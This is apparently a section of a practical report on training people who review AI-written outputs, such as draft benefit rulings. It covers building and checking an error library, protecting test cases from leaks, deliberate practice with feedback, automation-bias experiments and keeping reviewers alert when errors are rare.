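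The experts should work from the sources and write down their answers before they see each other's. They should also know the rules the reviewers apply. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the American exam's key. The questions may have been hard or the key wrong, but another possible reason is that most of the clinicians practised in Britain, where standards differ. Recchia and colleagues labelled all 97 unreliable and left them out of their results.

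A third expert can then adjudicate, seeing both sets of reasons but not who wrote them. What happens next depends on why the two disagreed:

- If one expert overlooked something, the evidence usually settles the matter and the case can stay.
- If the case is ambiguous, someone rewrites it or the key accepts more than one answer.
- If the profession itself is divided, the case should not count towards anyone's score. It can still be useful for discussion in a course.

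Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. One expert objected to 18 of the 48 questions on those grounds, so the researchers marked those questions and let users decide whether to include them.

People find it particularly hard to agree on what is wrong with an output that reaches the right conclusion by bad reasoning. In Python650, a second programmer's account of the fault in such AI explanations matched the first's only 26% of the time. An organisation should decide whether it considers such faults serious, and keep these outputs out of scored tests until its experts can agree on where the fault lies.

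An answer key can be wrong even when a leading expert wrote it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by specialists. The researchers initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers changed the key to accept each convention the agents had used.

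An organisation should therefore recheck the key whenever a strong reviewer disagrees with it, and also recheck some of the answers reviewers agree with. With only two possible verdicts, a reviewer can easily match a key that wrongly marks a flawed ruling as sound, whereas two physicists are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance.

Errors in the answer key do the most harm to the best reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the library's "sound" cases contain an error that the experts overlooked. Ana, who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of the cases that really are sound, would flag about 8% of the supposedly sound cases. A colleague with the same false-alarm rate who caught 90% of errors would flag about 9%, and so would appear more careless than Ana.

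### Rating difficulty and adding sound cases

An expert who has planted an error knows where it is, so she can't easily judge how hard it is to find. It is better to give the case to trial readers under normal time limits and count how many catch the error. The example team might call an error easy if at least 80% catch it, hard if fewer than half do, and medium otherwise. When 6 of 10 readers catch an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so finer grades would be meaningless. Results from practice can correct the rating later.

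Trial readers have to come from outside the team, because nobody can take a fair test on a case they have already read. An AI critic can do a rough first sort of the cases by difficulty. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors look for bugs that a critic sometimes missed, those bugs were also harder for the researchers to find.

The library needs at least as many sound cases as flawed ones, so that tests can measure false alarms as well as caught errors. When an expert plants an error in an output, the original can serve as the matching sound case if someone has checked it. A reviewer should not see both versions close together, because comparing them would reveal the error.

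Checking that an output is sound takes as much care as describing an error. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer using its comments, and in 24% of those cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without the critic, a second person marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected suspicious answers. But running an AI checker over the supposedly sound cases costs little and will probably find some that are flawed.

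Some of the sound cases should look wrong. The BlackBerry emissions figure that most workers wrongly rejected would be an excellent example. The flawed cases must not be recognisable by a change of style or formatting. To check this, the organisation can ask someone to pick out the altered outputs without seeing the sources. If that person does much better than chance, reviewers may learn to spot the editing instead of the error.

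### How large the library should be

The example team wants 15 flawed cases for each combination of 8 error types and 3 levels of difficulty, so it needs 360 in total. A reviewer who practises on 15 a week will use them up in 24 weeks. Fifteen a week is nearly four times the rate at which the reviewer meets serious errors in live work.

Fifteen cases per combination gives 45 per error type, which is barely enough to diagnose a weakness. If a reviewer catches 70% of 45 errors, her true rate for that type could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower. With only 15 cases per type, she would know very little about which type to work on.

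The team also has to hold some cases back for testing. If it reserves 5 of the 15 in each combination, 240 remain for practice, enough for 16 weeks. After that, it must add new cases or repeat old ones.

Live work will not supply all of these cases, so experts will have to plant most of the rare ones. If a type of error makes up 2% of the team's catches, the team catches about one a week, and collecting 45 would take 40 weeks even if they happened to cover all three levels of difficulty.

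Expert time is the largest expense. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. If two experts each spend half an hour per case on 360 flawed and 360 sound cases, they will need 720 hours in total, or 18 working weeks for one person, before any writing or adjudication. A small organisation might start with the three or four types of error that reviewers miss most, or share a library with others that use the same AI system.

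### Keeping cases secret

A test case is useless once reviewers know the answer. On a team of 20, news of a memorable ruling spreads quickly, so test cases belong in a separate store that few people can open. Near-copies can also leak answers, though less obviously. If a practice case and a test case differ only in the claimant's name, reviewers can answer the test case from memory. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found high rates of duplication in software vulnerability datasets used in published studies.

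Chandra and colleagues asked their specialists not to publish their solutions soon, but one solution appeared after the tests had finished. Some specialists had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the researchers could not rule out a leak through those tools. Cases in a library could leak the same way if an expert pastes them into an outside AI service for help with the wording.

Comparing scores can reveal whether answers have leaked. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests AI models' factual knowledge, has public and private questions. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the public questions. The example team could compare its reviewers' scores on cases used for months with their scores on new cases of the same difficulty. If the reviewers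 do much better on the old cases, and haven't practised on them, the answers have probably leaked.

Cases from live work contain information about people's wages, illnesses and disputes with employers. The organisation should replace names and identifying details, then have an expert reread the whole case, because a change can introduce a second error. For example, moving a date by a month may make an appeal look late. The record should not name the reviewer who missed the error, or colleagues will have a reason to hide errors they missed themselves.

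### Retiring cases

A library goes out of date as the law changes, reviewers learn the cases and AI systems change. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while in November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models from the same company can also differ widely. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

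If the example team's supplier switched from a model that guesses to one that rarely does, the reviewers would probably meet fewer invented facts and more missing information. Reviewers who trained on a library full of invented facts would then be looking for the wrong thing. Every few months, and after every change of model, the team should compare the errors in its library with those recently found in live work. It should keep a few examples of errors that have disappeared, since a later model may make them again.

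New cases should carry a date so that reviewers can see which ones come from the current model and which rules were in force at the time. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, describes plans for dated additions from newly published research.

Removing easy cases from a test lowers reviewers' scores even if their skill is unchanged. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions in its test that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. An organisation that wants to compare this year's reviewers with last year's should therefore keep some of the same secret cases in both tests and compare scores on those alone.

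## Practising with feedback on misses

Reading through an error library would teach reviewers what errors look like, but they have to judge each case before seeing the answer to find out whether they would have caught the error. *Deliberate practice* is repeated work of this kind on chosen weak points, at a suitable difficulty and with quick feedback.

### Deliberate practice and its critics

The idea comes from *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993), which reports on violinists at a Berlin music academy. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, compared with about 3,400 for those training to be music teachers. The hours counted as deliberate practice because the violinists spent them on tasks designed to improve their playing.

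In ordinary work, nobody chooses tasks for what they teach. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* describes this problem in medical training. Doctors who learn from whichever X-rays their patients happen to need often don't learn enough and can't work on their own weaknesses. A digital library of X-rays with verified diagnoses solves this problem, and an error library can do the same for reviewers of AI outputs.

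Psychologists disagree about how much deliberate practice explains differences in performance between people. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled earlier studies and found that practice accounted for 26% of these differences in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted activities that did not fit his definition of deliberate practice.

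A trainer doesn't need to settle that dispute. If every reviewer took the same course and improved by the same amount, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though the course had worked. Comparing people who trained in different ways is more useful. *Does Simulation-Based Medical Education With Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results Than Traditional Clinical Education?* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison across 14 studies and found a large advantage for simulation with deliberate practice. However, most of the studies taught procedures such as keyhole surgery or inserting a catheter, which have little in common with reading a draft.

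### How fast people improve

Reading X-rays is closer to reviewing, because the reader must decide whether something is wrong and where. Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees*, gave 115 trainee surgeons access to 1,609 children's X-rays, sorted by region of the body. For each image, the trainees judged whether it showed a fracture or dislocation, marked its position and graded its urgency, then immediately saw the correct answer. Between their first 25 cases and their last 25, their catch rate rose from 78% to 92% and their false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 5%, which raises *d′* from about 2.0 to 3.0.

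The trainees were to continue in each region until they scored at least 90% on both injured and uninjured cases. They reached this standard in 78% of attempts, after a median of 141 cases and 35 minutes. Some of them probably reached it through a lucky run, which would inflate the scores for the last 25 cases. There was no control group. X-rays are also quick to read, whereas 141 draft rulings at ten minutes each would take more than 23 hours.

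Other trainees improved much more slowly. Martin Pusic and colleagues had 18 trainee paediatricians judge 234 ankle X-rays, and showed them the radiologist's report after each one. For the first 20 or so cases the scores showed no pattern. The trainees learned fastest between the 21st case and the 50th, when the share of abnormal X-rays they had caught so far rose from 50% to 54%. By the end it was 60% and still rising slowly. That figure includes their early misses, so they were doing somewhat better by then. If the abnormal X-rays were evenly spread, the trainees caught about 62% of those in the last 184 cases. This is still a modest gain for so many cases, and it suggests that not every course will match the surgeons' results.

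The share of flawed cases in a practice set also affects what people learn. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) report in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* that when Pusic's group tested different mixes, sets with 50% to 70% abnormal images worked best. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, Van Geel, Kok and colleagues had 103 medical students practise on sets with either 30% or 70% normal images. In the test afterwards, students who had practised mostly on abnormal images caught more abnormalities but gave more false alarms than the other group. The mix seems to have changed how readily students called an image abnormal more than how well they could tell abnormal images from normal ones.

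An organisation that wants its reviewers to see many errors has to accept some of this effect. At the example team's live rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to read 750 outputs to see 15 serious errors. In a practice set where half the outputs are flawed, she would have to read only 30, but she may become too quick to flag outputs.

Practice sets should not consist entirely of hard cases either. In another experiment, 139 students with no medical training learned to spot hip fractures from a series of X-rays. After each one, they found out only whether they were right and where any fracture was. In less than an hour, the more able students were as accurate as certified radiologists. But students learned less from a set with extra images of the kinds people found difficult.

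### One practice session

Suppose Ana's next practice case is 0147 in the team's library. That draft refuses benefits to a claimant who resigned, but it leaves out the cut in her hours. The session has five steps.

1. Ana reads the draft with its sources, under her normal time limit. She then commits herself to one of four answers: definitely sound, probably sound, probably flawed or definitely flawed. She can't change it later. Without this step she could look at the answer and persuade herself that she would have noticed.
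2. If she thinks the draft is flawed, she marks the passage and cites the evidence. Rejecting the draft because of a clumsy sentence earns no credit.
3. She sees the right answer, the place in the draft where the error occurs, and the page of the hearing transcript that proves it.
4. If she missed the error, she and the trainer work out why.
5. A week or two later she gets another draft that leaves out an important fact, with a different claimant and a different dispute. If she catches the error, she has probably learned more than the answer to case 0147.

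The fourth step requires the most skill from the trainer. As with the referee who approved the wrong statute, Ana may not have opened the source, may have read it without realising that the cut in hours mattered, or may have seen that it mattered and then persuaded herself that it didn't.

The computer logs only whether she opened the transcript, and her memory won't be reliable once she knows the answer. Before the answer appears, she should therefore list on the form anything she considered flagging but didn't. If the missing hours are on that list, she recognised the error and dismissed it.

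Each reason for a miss needs different practice. If Ana did not open the transcript, she should work on cases she can get right only by following the checking procedure. If she read the page and saw nothing wrong, she should compare several resignations with and without good cause until she can tell them apart. If she dismissed a doubt that turned out to be right, she should practise acting on doubts.

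Ana's stated certainty helps the trainer decide which errors to spend time on. In Starvaggi and colleagues' programme, 7.8% of "definite" answers were wrong, compared with 23.7% of "probable" ones, so trainees had a fair idea of when they might be mistaken. An error that Ana passed as "definitely sound" deserves a longer discussion than one she was unsure about, because at work she would not have asked for help with it.

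### Timing and content of feedback

The surgeons saw the answer after every case. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), radiologists saw their mistakes only after reading a set of 60 breast X-rays. Neither experiment compared immediate with delayed feedback, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the feedback. Immediate feedback is better for finding the cause of a miss. Ana can explain why she passed a draft if the trainer asks within a few minutes, but after 30 more drafts she will have forgotten, and the trainer will have only the log. Immediate feedback is worse for measuring progress, because each answer may help with the next case.

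Feedback can also be about the outcome or the procedure. Outcome feedback gives Ana the right verdict and shows where the error was. Procedure feedback covers how she worked, for example that she approved a finding about the claimant's resignation without opening the transcript. The students who learned to see hip fractures needed only outcome feedback, but everything they needed was in the image. If an error shows up only in a source, a reviewer won't learn from the verdict alone which source to open or when.

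Outcome feedback can reward bad habits. If half the drafts in a practice set are flawed, Ana would be right about half the time by guessing. If she approves a sound draft without checking it, the feedback rewards her for skipping the check. The trainer should therefore review how she reached some of her correct answers as well as her misses.

Trainers are most likely to neglect false alarms, since a course about missed errors naturally concentrates on catching them. In the breast X-ray experiment, 25 radiologists in Vietnam practised on a set containing 19 tumours with a spiky, star-like outline, a type their colleagues had often missed. On a second set, their catch rate was 11% higher than before for all cancers and 21% higher for the spiky ones. But they also raised more false alarms, as the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared was 18.5% lower. One overall measure of how well they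 separated cancers from healthy cases fell by 5%, although another, which also depended on where they had marked the cancer, rose by 11%.

The second set was harder and there was no control group, so practice may not explain all of these changes, but the loss in specificity is still too large to ignore. The radiologists had seen plenty of healthy breasts, which made up 38 of the 60 practice cases, though Trieu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not chosen those cases to reduce false alarms.

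The library's sound cases that look wrong are useful for this practice. Boutis and colleagues found that some normal ankle X-rays were among the hardest images in their collection, and that trainees were no more certain about normal images than about abnormal ones. When Ana wrongly flags a sound draft, she should see the passage she doubted and the evidence that settles it, then get a similar case later, just as she would after a miss.

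Her score should also count both misses and false alarms, as the surgeons' standard did, but requiring 90% accuracy on sound cases would be too lenient for the example team. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the team would raise 392 needless flags a week, twice as many as now. It could instead require 80% accuracy on flawed cases and 95% on sound ones.

### Trials of training for work with automation

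Other studies have directly tested whether people can learn to catch a machine's errors the way they learn to read X-rays, and the results are mixed.

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, about half also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

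In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The two groups did about equally well at the next missed alarm, so the warned students had learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test. An organisation would rather its reviewers had that experience in training than while checking a real benefit claim.

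The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not called up all the spacecraft readings they needed to check it, but about a fifth had called up every one and still accepted the diagnosis.

The same researchers had earlier done the reverse experiment, giving students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Reviewers need to practise on both kinds of error, because a missed alarm resembles a fact left out of an AI draft and a wrong diagnosis resembles a false statement in one. The experiments were small and used students who had only just learned the task, but their results were consistent.

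*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who had practised on missed alarms overlooked 18% of them. Training may reduce automation bias, but an organisation should not plan as if the bias were gone.

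Training with an AI differs from practising on its errors. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments with medical students at a Chinese hospital. In one, 336 students attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten lung scans, then judged whether each of 30 other scans showed cancer. An AI outlined the suspicious spot on a scan, listed the spot's features and gave a probability of cancer. Some students had this help only in the workshop, some only in the test, some in both and some in neither.

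| AI help | Students' accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Workshop only | 71% |
| Test only | 75% |
| Workshop and test | 81% |

The AI alone was right on 83% of the test scans, so even the best group did slightly worse than if it had always accepted the AI's answer. Students who had the AI in the test rejected 65% of its wrong answers if they had also used it in the workshop, and 67% if they had not. Using it in the workshop therefore did not improve their catch rate, but it did make them less likely to reject a correct answer (16% instead of 23%). If each AI answer is treated as an output under review, *d′* rose from about 1.2 to 1.4, entirely because of fewer false alarms.

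The other experiment, with 240 students, showed that people can learn the subject itself from an AI. One group had the AI's help for the first 15 test scans and none for the last 15. On the last 15 they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had never used the AI. Students who had seen only the AI's outlines and probabilities in the workshop scored 82%. This is encouraging for teaching beginners the subject, at least with an AI that is usually right. The experiments did not test experienced doctors or follow the students long term.

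He and colleagues also simulated groups of three students deciding by majority vote. When the students had the AI in the workshop but not in the test, voting raised accuracy only from 71% to 73%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When they had it in both, voting raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. So a course can improve individual reviewers but still leave them prone to the same mistakes, which matters if two of them are to check the same output.

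General lessons about AI have done less well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave secondary-school students a short lesson before they solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong. The lesson did not reduce how often students accepted wrong advice, but it led them to ignore more of the correct advice. The students did not practise finding errors, so the result is evidence against general warnings but not against training as such.

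Extra help with checking is no substitute for practice either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 freelancers to answer hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to be useful, which may be one reason the list didn't help.

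The research made participants in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. A referee could do the same with a draft ruling by confirming the dates and the employer's name and then trusting the finding on good cause. Reviewers should therefore practise asking what evidence would show that the draft is wrong, and looking for that evidence first.

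In a separate experiment with 192 online workers, half read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it further. Their overall accuracy was not reliably better than the other half's, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it supports trying the method in a practice session but not adopting it for all live work.

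The largest gains come from training people to recognise faces made by AI. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to attend to their overall impression of a face. Participants considered six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable the face was, according to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). AI-made faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive, which untrained people often take as signs of a real person. Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled on faces not seen in training. Participants' confidence also came to match their accuracy. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gains.

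Other groups have had similar results. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a training session of 15 to 20 minutes, tested on more than 600 people, that helped them catch more AI faces with fewer false alarms. The training still helped in a surprise test 20 days later. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that people with exceptional face-recognition ability identified 41% of fake faces without training, while others with similar ability reached 64% accuracy after a brief course.

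These experiments show that short training can improve detection, not just make people more suspicious. But the participants started out worse than chance because they were reading the cues backwards, so correcting one mistaken belief could help them a lot. Output reviewers already know that an AI wrote the draft, and a draft that cites the wrong statute may look just like one that cites the right one. The cues may also be short-lived. Dawel's team trained people on faces from a program called StyleGAN and does not yet know whether the training works for other generators.

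| Trial | Effect on catching errors or fakes | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: practice on missed alarms | Students overlooked far fewer faults at the first missed alarm; no change for wrong diagnoses | More monitoring while the aid was silent |
| He and colleagues: AI help in a medical workshop | None | Students rejected fewer correct answers |
| Puppart and Aru: general lesson on AI | None | Students ignored more correct advice |
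| Recchia and colleagues: AI-written list of points to research | None | Participants moved less towards correct answers |
| Dawel and colleagues: practice on AI-made faces | Accuracy nearly doubled | Confidence matched accuracy |

In the two trials where detection improved, people practised on the same kind of failure they were later tested on. None of the trials gave professionals weeks of practice on written AI outputs, so the plan below is an informed guess.

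### A 12-week plan for the example team

Each reviewer works through 30 practice cases a week, 15 of which contain a serious error. In live work, she sees about four serious errors a week. If she catches 70% of the errors in practice, she will miss about 54 over 12 weeks and get an explanation of each one. At the same catch rate in live work, she would miss about 14 and hear about few of them.

| Weeks | Flawed cases | When answers appear | Purpose |
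|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30, spread over all eight error types | After the last case | Find each reviewer's starting point |
| 3–5 | 45, grouped by type, with a short lesson before each group | After each case | Teach the checking procedure and the AI system's known failures |
| 6–10 | 75 in mixed order, about half of them aimed at the reviewer's weak points | After each case | Correct individual weaknesses |
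| 11–12 | 30, spread over all eight error types | After the last case | Measure the change |

Each block includes an equal number of sound cases. The plan uses 180 of the 240 flawed cases in the practice library and keeps the other 60 as spares. It leaves out errors that no reviewer on the team knows enough to catch.

The lessons come before the practice because van Geel and colleagues found that students who had instruction first gave fewer false alarms, and they advise this order for advanced learners. Shah, Sibbald and colleagues compared grouped cases with mixed ones in *Online self‐study of chest X‐rays shows no difference* and found neither better. The plan groups cases first so that the trainer can explain one type at a time, then mixes them because a reviewer at work doesn't know which error to expect.

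Ana will miss about nine of the 30 errors in the first two weeks. That is roughly one for each of the eight error types, which is far too few to show that she is weak on any particular type. The trainer should group her misses by cause instead. If she had not opened the relevant source in six of the nine cases, it is fairly clear that her weak point is checking sources. The team's results can show which types of error are hard for everyone, since 20 reviewers will have made 600 judgments on flawed cases.

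To measure progress, the team should prepare two sets of cases for the first and last fortnights. Half the reviewers start with one set and half with the other, and they swap at the end. Otherwise a harder final set could hide an improvement, as may have happened with the breast X-rays. The results will still be imprecise for any one person. If Ana catches 21 out of 30 errors at the start and 24 out of 30 at the end, her rate has risen by 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 22 points. For the whole team, the margin is about 5 points, or somewhat more because the reviewers share cases. If ten reviewers began the course 12 weeks later and took both sets while they waited, the team would also have a control group.

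At ten minutes for each case and two for the feedback, the course takes Ana six hours a week, so her manager has to assign her about 36 fewer live outputs each week. For 20 reviewers over 12 weeks, the total is 1,440 hours. If the course halved the misses that training can affect, which would be a good result, the team would catch five more errors a week. That would be 260 in the following year if the reviewers kept their skill, though they may not, as a later section explains. Each extra error caught would then take about five and a half hours of practice, or about eight hours including the 720 that experts spent checking the library. Sending medical questions to a specialist takes 40 readings per extra catch, or nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. The two measures take similar amounts of time per extra catch, and they catch different errors.

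Checkers will probably score higher in practice than at work. Hardy, Flintham and Lewis (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, found a catch rate of 87.1% on image collections with many abnormal cases, compared with 78.5% on a more realistic mix. The catch rate is harder to measure in live work and may require planting errors, which the next section discusses. False alarms are easier to track because a colleague checks every flag. Ana now raises about ten needless flags a week. If that rises to 20 during the course, the practice sets, in which half the cases are flawed, have probably lowered her threshold for flagging, and the trainer should give her a larger share of sound cases.

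## Keeping reviewers alert when errors are rare

Ana can learn what an error looks like through practice, but at work 98 of every 100 outputs she reads contain no errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know what they are looking for. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search imitation X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they wanted.

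Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose an odd phrase turns up in half of flawed rulings and in 5% of sound ones. If half the rulings are flawed, a ruling with that phrase has a 91% chance of being flawed. If 2% are flawed, the chance is only 17%, so a referee who wanted to be right as often as possible would ignore the phrase. But letting a wrong ruling through usually does more harm than a needless second look.

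Experienced professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the full group had missed 30% in ordinary work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six.

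The radiologists knew that no patient depended on the laboratory session, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, but people who know they are in a study may also try harder. The false alarm rate was lower in ordinary work (20%, compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Together these figures give a *d′* of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory. In ordinary work, the radiologists seem to have been more reluctant to flag an image and somewhat worse at telling which images showed cancer.

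Most experiments find only that people become more reluctant to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while *d′* did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

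### Attempts to correct it

The effect is hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe and a larger group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing everyone to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find rare targets was showing them short bursts of images in which targets were common.

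In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people judged 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 other images interrupted the series. Half of these contained a target, and the computer told people whether they had been right. People then missed no larger a share of the targets among the 1,000 images than in the blocks. They also raised more false alarms, so *d′*, which measures how well they could tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same. Other experiments found that the effect of a block fades within a few dozen images.

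Chen and Howe add that common decoys helped if they were the same kind of object as the rare target. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Bursts may help professionals more. In 2013 Wolfe's group gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many banned objects. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, as Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Chen and Howe report that the screeners' *d′* also rose, as it had in an earlier test of laboratory staff who screen cervical smears.

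The example team could imitate this without adding practice cases. During the 12-week course, each reviewer works through 30 practice cases a week, half of them flawed. If she does six at the start of each day instead of all 30 on a Friday, she will begin her live work soon after seeing several errors. The benefit might last a good part of the day, since she reads fewer than 40 live outputs in that time, but this is a guess because a draft takes minutes to read and the images in the experiments took seconds.

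### Fatigue and wandering attention

Looking for rare errors is also dull, and people's attention declines over time. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing signals towards the end of their watches. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and reported the occasional double step. After the first half-hour, they missed noticeably more of them.

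This *vigilance decrement* grows with time on the task, whereas a reviewer who expects few errors may, from the first output of the day, be reluctant to flag anything. Mackworth's signals also disappeared if nobody noticed them at once. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such signals with medical screening, where an image stays in view until the reader moves on. A draft ruling also stays in view, so a referee whose attention lapses briefly can reread it.

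Airports limit how long screeners look at X-rays, but little evidence supports the limits. The EU allows 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over a session. American screeners stop after 30 minutes, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) write that the origin of that limit is unclear. Neither limit is much use to a referee, who would read two or three drafts in that time.

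Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the prevalence effect to lapses of attention, after testing 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, because someone whose mind wanders passes flawed and sound outputs alike, which should lower *d′*, just as Ana's fell when she approved half her outputs without reading them. Both causes may contribute, and they need different remedies. A break may help a reviewer whose mind is wandering, but it won't change her expectation that the next draft will be fine.

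### From images to text and code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking for objects in pictures. The experiments on AI outputs described earlier can't show how rarity affects reviewers, because errors were far more common in them than in most reviewers' work. If the prevalence effect extends to reading, the same people would catch a smaller share of errors in live work than they did in those experiments.

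The effect probably extends to reading, at least in part. Caruso and colleagues describe one leading account, in which rarity changes how much evidence people need before they call something a target and how long they search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A referee similarly decides how suspicious a finding must be before she flags it and how many sources to open before she approves the draft. Stopping early may do more damage in text, because a screener may still glimpse a knife before she moves on, while a referee can't see that a statute is the wrong one if she never opens it.

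*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) treats overlooking a typo as the same kind of error as a driver failing to see a cyclist. But unlike typos, many of the errors that matter in AI outputs are not visible on the page.

As the AI improves and errors become rarer, reviewers might start flagging trivial faults instead of missing serious ones. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they sometimes stretch a category to include milder cases as it becomes rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image strengthens the usual shift towards flagging less. Output reviewers judge one draft at a time and seldom learn whether they were right to approve it. An organisation can tell which is happening only by tracking both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

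People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the example team's work, an error type that makes up 2% of all serious errors appears in 0.04% of outputs, so Ana would come across it about once every 12 weeks.

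### Threat image projection

Airports add false threats to baggage scans because real ones are rare. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and a message immediately shows whether the software had inserted one. She also gets a message if she misses an inserted threat. After she catches an inserted threat, she looks at the image of the bag again without it, because the bag might contain a real weapon. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed using simulated threats in other jobs where people overlook rare events.

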